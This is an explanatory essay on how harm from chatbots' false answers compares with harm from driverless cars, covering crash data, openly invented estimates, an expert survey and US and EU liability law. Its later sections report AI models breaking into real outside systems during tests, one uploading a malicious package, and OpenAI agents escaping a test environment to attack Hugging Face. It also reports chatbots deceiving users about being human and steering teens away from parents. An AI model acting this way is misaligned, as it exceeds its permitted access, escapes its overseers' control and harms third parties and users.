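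### Why chatbots have no injury rate

An injury rate is a count of injuries divided by a measure of use. For automated vehicles, the count comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It requires named companies to report certain crashes, including those in which someone died or went to hospital, if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. IIHS (2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

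The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA therefore warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure, so a company with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles. Waymo's injury rate can be calculated because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. If a competitor kept its mileage secret, the public could not calculate a rate from its published crash count.

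Chatbot companies can count every message, but they seldom find out what a user did afterwards. A driverless car's sensors register an impact straight away, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's bad medical advice may close the chat and fall ill a month later. The doctors in the bromide case learned of ChatGPT's role only because their patient recovered enough to tell them. Manufacturers of driver-assistance systems have a milder version of this problem. According to NHTSA, they may not hear about a crash unless the car's owner contacts them.

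It is also unclear what unit of chatbot use would correspond to a mile driven. If a company divided injuries by all messages, the rate would fall whenever people sent more harmless requests, such as for poems, even if the number of injuries stayed the same. A useful rate would count only questions whose answers could do serious damage. Companies can sort conversations this way to some extent. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But this estimate is based on what people wrote and doesn't measure what happened to them.

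A crash usually leaves better evidence than a conversation. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed about a collision in Las Vegas in July 2026. At 9:40 a.m., a Waymo car with its right turn signal on was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit it from behind. The SUV then struck a utility pole, rolled back and hit the car again. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. An investigator might dispute parts of Waymo's account, but it gives the time, the order of events and the state of the software. An equally complete report on an injury involving a chatbot would need to include the conversation, the user's reasons for acting and their medical history.

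### A calculation with invented figures

Without a measured rate, the total harm from false answers can only be a product of estimates:

serious harms a day = consequential questions asked × share answered wrongly × share followed × share ending in serious harm

Suppose that people ask chatbots 10 million consequential questions a day, that 1% of the answers are wrong, that people follow half of the wrong ones, and that 0.1% of those they follow end in serious harm. These figures are all invented. They give

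10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 50 serious harms a day

or about 18,000 a year. If only 0.01% of followed wrong answers end in serious harm, the total is 5 a day. If 1% do, it is 500. Nobody has measured this share, and all three values seem possible, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 1,800 to 180,000 a year before any doubt about the other figures.

Of the factors in the product, we know the most about the share of wrong answers that people follow. In the puzzle experiments, people adopted between about 40% and 80% of wrong answers, depending on whether we count the puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Even if real users are several times more careful, the uncertainty about this share is small compared with the uncertainty about how often a followed error leads to serious harm. The share of questions answered wrongly varies enormously with the question and the model,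 and the number of consequential questions depends on what counts as consequential.

The estimates also have to cover the same questions. Suppose only 100,000 of the 10 million questions are dangerous, and that acting on a wrong answer to one of these causes serious harm 10% of the time. If chatbots get 1% of them wrong, the total is still 50 a day. But if dangerous questions are harder and chatbots get 5% of them wrong, the total is 250 a day, even though the error rate across all 10 million questions could still be 1%. A researcher who measured accuracy on ordinary questions would miss four fifths of the harm. The estimate could also be too high if people check answers more carefully when their health or savings are at risk.

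The same invented figures give a rough idea of how rarely wrong answers would have to lead to serious harm for chatbots to cause less of it than Waymo's cars. Quartz put Waymo's mileage at over 220 million by the end of March 2026, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, and at three serious crashes per 271 million miles, they would have one about every 160 days. If people follow 50,000 wrong answers a day, they follow about eight million in that time, so chatbots would cause serious harm less often than the cars only if fewer than about one in eight million of those answers led to it.

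It would be surprising if serious harm were that rare. But the comparison comes out this way mainly because Waymo's fleet is still small and seldom crashes, and many of its crashes are other drivers' fault. It doesn't show that a wrong answer is more dangerous than a steering error. If a car veers into a cyclist, an injury is likely, whereas most wrong answers probably do no lasting damage.

### Point by point

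| | False answer from a chatbot | Error by a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Potentially hundreds of millions of users | People in or near each car |
| Severity per event | Usually none, occasionally death | Often a dent, occasionally death |
| Delay before harm | Minutes to years | Seconds |
| Repetition of one flaw | Across users who ask similar questions, though answers vary | Across cars with the same software |
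| Visibility | Often nobody connects the harm to the answer | Usually obvious at once |
| Reversibility | A correction can prevent harm if it comes before the person acts | Almost no time for a correction |
| Assigning cause | Needs the chat, the person's reasons and evidence about the injury | Sensor data help, but several drivers may share the blame |

Most events of both kinds are minor. In 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. At worst, either kind of error can kill. But a crash rarely injures more than a few people, while a false output that an institution relies on can damage hundreds of lives, as Horizon's did.

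In either case, a flaw in the software can affect every system that runs it. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the regulator identified 16 crashes of vehicles using software from Avride, another driverless-car company. Some vehicles had changed lanes into the path of others or failed to stop for stationary ones. Every vehicle had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one crash caused a minor injury. In August 2026, Avride recalled the software, which was running in 223 vehicles.

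A flaw in a popular chatbot can reach about a million times as many people as there were vehicles in that recall. But it may not affect all of them, since similar questions can get opposite answers, as Bean and colleagues saw. A driving flaw can be intermittent too, since it causes a crash only in certain traffic.

A software update can stop a flaw from causing new crashes, and Avride's was due to reach its whole fleet by the end of August. Updating a chatbot stops it from repeating a bad answer but doesn't help people who already believe it. A company could in principle search its records and warn everyone who received a dangerous answer, possibly before it harmed them. Someone told to stop a medicine may have days or weeks in which a warning could still help, whereas a car's passengers don't have that time.

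The same delay makes the cause harder to find, because other possible explanations accumulate. The cause of a crash can also be disputed, but investigators know that the crash happened and when.

### What incident collections can show

Several organisations collect reports of all kinds of harm from AI, but these reports don't supply the missing rates. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs one of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news articles. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it.

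The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news stories and labels them with the help of AI. One of its records, *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence*, classes the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues as an "AI incident" involving psychological harm. A count of the monitor's incidents would therefore include these experiments alongside real injuries.

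One odd record proves little about the rest, but the reliance on news creates a more general problem. Let B and D be the true numbers of harms through belief and of direct physical harms, and let b and d be the shares of each that journalists report. Then

ratio of the two in the collection = (B ÷ D) × (b ÷ d)

If a robotaxi crash is 100 times as likely to make the news as an injury from a false answer, equal numbers of records would mean that false answers had caused 100 times as many injuries. The true ratio between these two likelihoods is unknown. Robotaxi crashes happen in public and interest local reporters even when nobody gets hurt, whereas a person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine at home rarely makes the news. But a lawsuit against OpenAI over a death can generate hundreds of articles.

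Although these collections can't show how common a type of harm is, they are still useful because a single well-documented record can show that it is possible.

### What experts expect

When researchers lack counts, they sometimes ask experts to estimate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, experts give their ratings anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

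The survey covered the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. For each category in which they had expertise, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. These were the five categories with the highest average severity if nobody took extra precautions:

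| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts rated false information close to weapons and cyberattacks in average severity, but much less likely to cause a catastrophe. They must therefore have put more weight on intermediate levels of harm from false information. For deaths, "substantial" meant 1 to 99, and "severe" meant up to a million. The experts also rated false information above "lack of capability or robustness", the category that would include a car that brakes too late.

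These ratings don't mean that the experts expected chatbots to injure more people than cars. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and a "global breakdown of truth and trust", and each expert could decide which to think about. Someone who rated false information as severe may have been thinking of elections rather than poisonings. Different experts also rated different risks. Only 71 of the experts claimed expertise in false information, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

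When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, false information was not in the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence campaigns came third, with 22.1%, so deliberate falsehoods seem to have worried the group more than accidental ones. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth on this question but 20th out of 24 on severity. The apparent seriousness of harm from bad advice therefore depends a good deal on whether one classes it as false information or overreliance.

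The experts disagreed widely in their comments. One thought that even unlimited spending might not keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years, and pointed to scams, the pandemic and trade wars. Those examples include losses from ordinary fraud and human falsehoods as well as from AI. Another was sceptical because people already get so much misinformation from sources such as television news, and wrote that the "extra misinformation harm actually has a ceiling".

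Estimates of physical harm can be just as vague. An expert on dangerous capabilities guessed that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in Russia's war against Ukraine, a range as wide as the one in the invented chatbot calculation. A comparison with Waymo also leaves out weapons, which may account for most of the physical harm that AI does.

Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that such specialists give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The survey is better evidence that informed people take the risk from false information seriously than that false information has a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

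### Books and doctors are wrong too

People acted on bad advice long before chatbots existed. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that misdiagnosis leaves about 795,000 Americans dead or permanently disabled each year. They also multiplied estimates together: the number of new cases of each disease, the share that doctors miss, and the share of missed cases that end badly. But they took many of those figures from medical studies, and no equivalent studies exist for chatbot conversations.

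Doctors typically see far sicker people than those who consult chatbots, so the two totals don't show whether doctors or chatbots are the safer advisers. Given these totals, though, the relevant figure seems to be the harm chatbots add. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises developers to compare any increase in risk with an appropriate base case.

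Even if a chatbot's accuracy stays the same, the harm it adds depends on what people would have done otherwise. In the invented example, the chatbot is wrong on 1% of questions and people follow half of its wrong answers, so they follow a wrong answer on 0.5% of questions. If they would otherwise have used websites that were wrong 3% of the time, and followed 30% of the errors, they would have followed a wrong answer on 0.9% of questions, and the chatbot would prevent 40 serious harms a day. If they would otherwise have called a nurse who was wrong 0.5% of the time, and followed 60% of the errors, the figure would be 0.3%, and the chatbot would add 20 serious harms a day.

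Choosing the base case can be difficult even for a well-understood tool. One of the Delphi experts described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants and may die. The obvious comparison is with a more accurate blood test, but those patients' insurance might not pay for the test, and the expert asked whether that should make the harm from the formula count for more or less.

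For chatbots, the base case probably differs between users. People around Scott Winters were telling him to go to hospital, so by his account ChatGPT's answers replaced better advice. For someone who can't afford a doctor, a chatbot's answer may replace a guess. Other people would never have asked anyone, so any harm a false answer does to them is new.

The claim that harm from misinformation has an upper limit is more convincing for politics than for personal advice. A voter who already hears many false claims may not be much affected by one more. But before chatbots, few people had a source that would answer detailed questions about their own symptoms at any hour, so chatbots may cause mistakes that television news could not. They may also correct more mistakes than they cause.

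### Answers that prevent harm

The vehicle figures already account for benefits, because they compare Waymo's cars with the human drivers they might replace. On 24 September 2026, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries thanks to its cars. Nobody can identify those people, because the number is the injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance minus those Waymo had, assuming at least one injured person in each.

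A similar estimate for chatbots would have to include people who got to hospital in time because of a correct answer. In the invented example, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. If people follow half of each, and wrong answers cause one serious harm for every 1,000 followed, right answers need to prevent only one for every 99,000 followed to offset that harm.

That seems achievable, and the tool that helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer errors is some evidence that correct advice can matter. But a right answer prevents harm only if the person would otherwise have done something worse. Many people who learn from a chatbot that chest pain is an emergency would have called an ambulance anyway. Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment made no better decisions with a chatbot than with sources they chose themselves.

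Even if chatbots did more good than harm overall, the person who received the wrong answer would be no better off. If an update could have prevented an injury at little cost, the chatbot's help to someone else is not a good reason for the company to have skipped the update. Total benefits and harms are useful for deciding whether people should use chatbots for medical questions at all, but less useful for deciding how many of the remaining errors a company should fix.

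### Is it really a separate kind of harm?

Believing a false AI output can put someone in the hospital, so separating this harm from physical harm is artificial when counting injuries. A man with bromide poisoning is physically injured, and a report that listed him under both "misinformation" and "physical harm" would count him twice.

The distinction is still useful for prevention because the two kinds of harm need different safeguards, such as better sensors to protect pedestrians and second opinions to protect people from false answers. People are also more likely to notice when an AI system causes physical harm directly, which is why the data on crashes are much better than the data on harm from chatbots.

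Some harms fit neither route. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that some of their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

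The models acted on the world directly, as a car does, and the intrusions did not require anyone at the affected companies to believe a false statement. But the models entered computer networks and injured no one. Such an intrusion can expose data, damage a system or lead to an expensive investigation. Comparing chatbots only with cars and robots would leave out this damage, which may become more common as companies let AI systems operate other software.

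One of the four cases could also have led to harm through belief. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, a site from which programmers download ready-made code. The upload was a direct action, but such a package generally does further damage only if a programmer, or a program acting for one, installs it. A programmer who installed it would probably have believed it was safe.

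## How do law and safety rules treat the two kinds of harm?

In an American court, someone hurt by a car with defective brakes can usually recover money from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, under a rule called strict liability. Someone hurt because they believed a false statement normally has to prove that whoever made it was careless or dishonest, and that relying on it was reasonable. Chatbots are hard to fit into these rules because they are products whose output is statements.

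### The mushroom book and the compass

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms they could safely eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) explained why the federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a book's publisher. Strict liability applies to products because manufacturers are in the best position to bear the cost of injuries and buyers can't protect themselves against some defects. But if authors and publishers had to pay for injuries even when they had done nothing wrong, fewer people might be willing to share ideas. The readers who sued suggested limiting strict liability to books of instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought no court could draw this line clearly because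 ideas are so often linked to action.

The readers' better argument was that several courts had already classed aeronautical charts as products. Sneed compared a chart to a compass and added that software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar. He thought the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass.

He also noted that a compass maker can be liable if the compass malfunctions and leads someone over a cliff, not only if it explodes in their hand. That person is hurt because they believed a false reading, so American product law already covers some harm that comes from believing false information. The law distinguishes tools from expression, and a chatbot can resemble either. It is a lot like a faulty compass when it gives a wrong drug dose, but more like a book when it gives advice on how to live well.

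The readers' negligence claim failed too, because the court held that publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of their books. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. A company that trains a chatbot, tests its answers and can change its behaviour has much more control over the content. The federal judges were applying California law, but their decision doesn't bind California's own courts. Scott Winters, who has no connection with the mushroom case, is suing OpenAI in one of those courts.

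### Liability for careless statements

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under section 311, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably relies on it. The person can be negligent by failing to check the information or in how they communicate it, so an overconfident tone might count.

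*Garcia v. Superior Court* (Panelli, 1990) applied this section to a parole officer in California. A murderer on parole had threatened to kill his former partner. According to her children's complaint, the officer knew this but told her, "He's not going to come looking for you." The man kidnapped and killed her. The court held that the officer had no general duty to volunteer information, but had to take reasonable care once he chose to discuss the danger.

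The complaint was still inadequate because it did not allege that the woman had believed the officer. It described her as afraid of the man, so the reassurance probably had not changed what she did. The court let her children amend the complaint to allege that she had actually and reasonably relied on the officer's words.

Parts of this reasoning would help someone suing over a chatbot's medical advice. Panelli explained that the duty can apply to anyone who gives information while pursuing their own interests and should realise that someone's safety may depend on it. Where the harm is physical, the duty can apply even if the information was free. A chatbot also answers one person's question about their own situation, as the parole officer did, whereas a mushroom book gives every reader the same text.

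Reliance is likely to be harder to prove. Chat logs may show that someone followed an answer, but a company can argue that its warnings made it unreasonable to follow it. The experiments in which people followed most wrong answers are relevant because they show that such reliance is common. But a court asks what a reasonable person would do, and it can find a common behaviour careless.

A person can also be hurt because somebody else believed a falsehood. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, decided by California's highest court in 1997, a pupil said that a school administrator had assaulted her. His former employers had written favourable references for him despite allegedly knowing of earlier complaints. The court allowed her claims against them even though she had never seen the references. It quoted section 310, the rule for knowing falsehoods, which expressly includes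 harm caused by a third person who acted on the statement. By the same reasoning, a patient might have a claim if a doctor believed a program's false output and gave the wrong treatment.

### When the only loss is money

Different rules apply if a false statement costs someone money without injuring them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained the distinction in a 2024 ruling on a claim by a Mr King against the business Auto Max. Both sides had cited section 552 of the Restatement, which covers financial loss, but the judge applied section 311 because King said the false statement had put him at risk of physical injury.

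Section 552 is narrower. As quoted in *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a guide to Arizona law, it covers people who supply false information to guide others in "their business transaction", if they do so in the course of business or in another transaction in which they have a financial interest. The supplier must have failed to take reasonable care, and the person who lost money must have justifiably relied on the information.

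A Canadian case shows that such a claim can succeed against a company that runs a chatbot. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the correct policy was easy to establish, and his loss was the difference between two fares. Few people who follow bad investment advice could prove their case as easily.

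Courts limit claims for purely financial loss because one mistake can affect a huge number of people. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019) concerned a leak that led about 15,000 people to move out of their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's highest court ruled against them because none had suffered physical injury or property damage, and it saw no workable way to decide which of the many people who had lost income should be compensated.

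The main exception covers people whom a transaction was meant to benefit. Cuéllar gives the example of an heir who lost an inheritance because a notary prepared the will badly. He also describes an earlier case in which investors sued an auditor over a report on a company that later failed. The court limited claims for negligent misrepresentation to people the report was specifically meant to benefit, even though losses to other investors were foreseeable.

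Someone who asks a chatbot a tax question is the intended recipient of the answer, so they have a stronger claim than the businesses near the gas leak. Their business partner, who may lose just as much, would find it harder to recover damages. But the user may have accepted terms of service that limit what the company has to pay.

### The user's own decision

A defendant may argue that the user's decision to act broke the causal link between the false answer and the injury. Lawyers call such a later event an intervening cause. If a driver hits a pedestrian and a thief then steals the pedestrian's wallet, the driver may not have to pay for the wallet.

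This argument is weaker when the statement invited the user's decision. Section 311 makes careless speakers liable for harm caused by what people do in reliance on false information, so a user's decision to act on the information can't automatically end the speaker's liability. The argument is stronger when a user ignores the answer or changes the plan in a way nobody could have expected. The man with bromide poisoning may have applied a remark about cleaning products to his food, and if he did, a court might not hold ChatGPT's maker responsible.

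The kind of claim can affect what happens if the user was careless. Unreasonable reliance can defeat a claim for negligent misstatement entirely. In a product or ordinary negligence claim in California, a user's carelessness usually only reduces the award:

award = value of the injury × (1 − user's share of the fault)

If a jury values an injury at $1 million and finds the user 40% at fault, the company pays $600,000. A user who ignored obvious warnings therefore has a good reason to sue over the chatbot's design rather than the accuracy of a particular answer.

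### A chatbot as a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to role-playing characters on the Character.AI app. She alleges that the app "misrepresents itself as a real person", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes its argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot produces.

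On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead (Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025)). She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. According to Law360, she also ruled that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

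That distinction resembles the one between a compass and a book, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. The app's alleged pretence of being a real person was expressed in conversations, but it could also have been a design decision, since a developer can train a chatbot to say that it's a machine. An ordinary hallucination can also be described either way. The false sentence is expression, but Kalai and colleagues traced such sentences partly to tests that reward guessing, and a developer can choose different tests.

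Critics thought the ruling gave too little weight to free speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's free-speech analysis "cursory" and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. But treating chatbot output as speech would not end every lawsuit over a false answer. Fraud and misrepresentation are usually speech too, and Sneed listed misrepresentation among the laws that still apply to the content of books.

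Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that early wins like this one would give people false hope about how such lawsuits will end. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the app was defective or an appeal court had reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it.

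### Design claims and medical licences

The people now suing OpenAI over medical advice have followed the same approach of criticising what the company built. Winters's lawsuit claims that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of public safety. Judges often assess such choices with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a simple form, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

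B < p × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is how much it reduces the probability of injury, and L is the size of the loss. For a car, B might be mainly the price of a better sensor. For a chatbot, it should also include the harm done when people reject correct advice, because highlighting uncertain words made people less willing to follow right answers as well as wrong ones. A precaution that costs almost nothing to program can therefore be expensive.

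Winters also argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence, CBS News reports. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, makes a similar claim. He was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor.

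This claim could help get around the mushroom case. States have long required a licence to diagnose and treat people, but not to write a book about medicine. Tailored advice on what someone should take looks more like treatment than a book does. OpenAI responds that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. The lawyers would still have to show that the advice caused the injury, since an unlicensed person can give good advice. If courts accepted the argument broadly, chatbots might stop giving the detailed answers that help people who can't see a doctor.

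Lawmakers have begun to address some false statements by AI. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and injured users can sue. A similar rule could have applied to "Big sis Billie", the chatbot that Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet, if one had been in force where he lived. California also forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Neither rule prohibits a chatbot from giving the wrong dose of a drug if it discloses that it's a machine.

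### Lawsuits by American states

State governments can sue without showing that a particular answer injured a particular person. In October 2026, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

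OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that it wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Those figures don't settle the states' claims, because a small number of users could still be seriously harmed.

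Consumer-protection laws generally prohibit misleading the public about a product, and a state can often win without proving that any particular customer believed the claim and lost something. A court could therefore find that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety without deciding what happened to Winters. But a penalty paid to a state does not necessarily compensate anyone who was injured.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is mainly about what AI systems did, not what they told people. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a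 half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California claims that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers or interferes with the community at large. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change the practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties. It also accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly because the company itself, rather than a chatbot, allegedly misled the public about its safeguards.

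OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He also said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' models did break into outside systems during tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But that does not show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate, which the court will have to decide.

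Barmann compares California's case with one that Florida's attorney general filed in June 2026, claiming that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these state cases.

### What the European Union covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The directive covers:

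- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

An injured person can also claim financial losses that follow from this damage, such as wages lost while in hospital. But financial loss alone does not create liability under the directive. It would therefore not cover money lost through a chatbot's bad tax advice, though national contract or negligence law might.

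The directive also excludes information from the definition of a product, and its preamble gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled similarly under the older directive, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of the intended two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

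A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case. Its answer is information, but the software that produced it is a product, and people buy that software for its answers. The directive also treats some digital services as part of a product, and its preamble gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. Courts will have to decide whether a false medical answer is more like the newspaper column or the traffic data.

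If it counts as a product defect, the directive makes the case easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National law can still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence law, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

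The EU's AI Act focuses on prevention. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions are met:

1. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect.
2. They do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
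4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive AI covers physical, psychological and financial harm, including harm that builds up over time. An ordinary hallucination probably falls outside the ban because nobody purposefully used a deceptive technique. A chatbot designed to pass as a lonely woman and invite men to visit is much more likely to fall within it. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

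The Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm, so it is broad enough to cover harm through belief. The duty to report such incidents applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, and, under a separate article, to companies with the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover every chatbot. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, but left the manipulation ban and the definition of a serious incident unchanged.

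A reporting duty also works only if the company finds out about the harm, which chatbot companies seldom do.

### What developers promise to watch for

Some AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this ability if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

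OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had listed it as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the revised version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

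OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The evidence that persuasive effects often fade, and that corrections can undo them, gives some support to treating persuasion as less urgent than a biological weapon. But people may act on a false belief before it fades or is corrected.

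The two companies may disagree less than these decisions suggest. Both signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess four risks in their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, even though it no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework.

The threshold in DeepMind's framework requires manipulation on a severe scale, and the risks tracked in OpenAI's framework involve disasters. Neither framework was designed for a mistaken answer that poisons one person. Both companies handle everyday errors through training, warnings and usage policies, which they can change more freely than a law.

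### Harms that fall between the rules

Some harms through belief have a possible legal remedy but a serious obstacle in the way.

| Harm | What might apply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A user poisons themselves after a false answer | Negligent misstatement or defective design | Proving what the answer was and that it was reasonable to follow it |
| A user loses savings through false tax advice | Contract law or section 552 | Terms of service, and no cover for purely financial loss under the EU directive |
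| Police jail an innocent person after a false face match | A lawsuit against the police | Section 311 covers physical harm, so a claim against the software's maker is harder |
| A tenant drops a valid claim after false legal advice | The same rules as for tax advice | The tenant may never learn that the advice was wrong |
| A voter changes their mind because of an invented fact | Some election and fraud laws | No measurable loss to any one person |

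People prosecuted in England because of a computer error also have to overcome the presumption that the computer was working properly.

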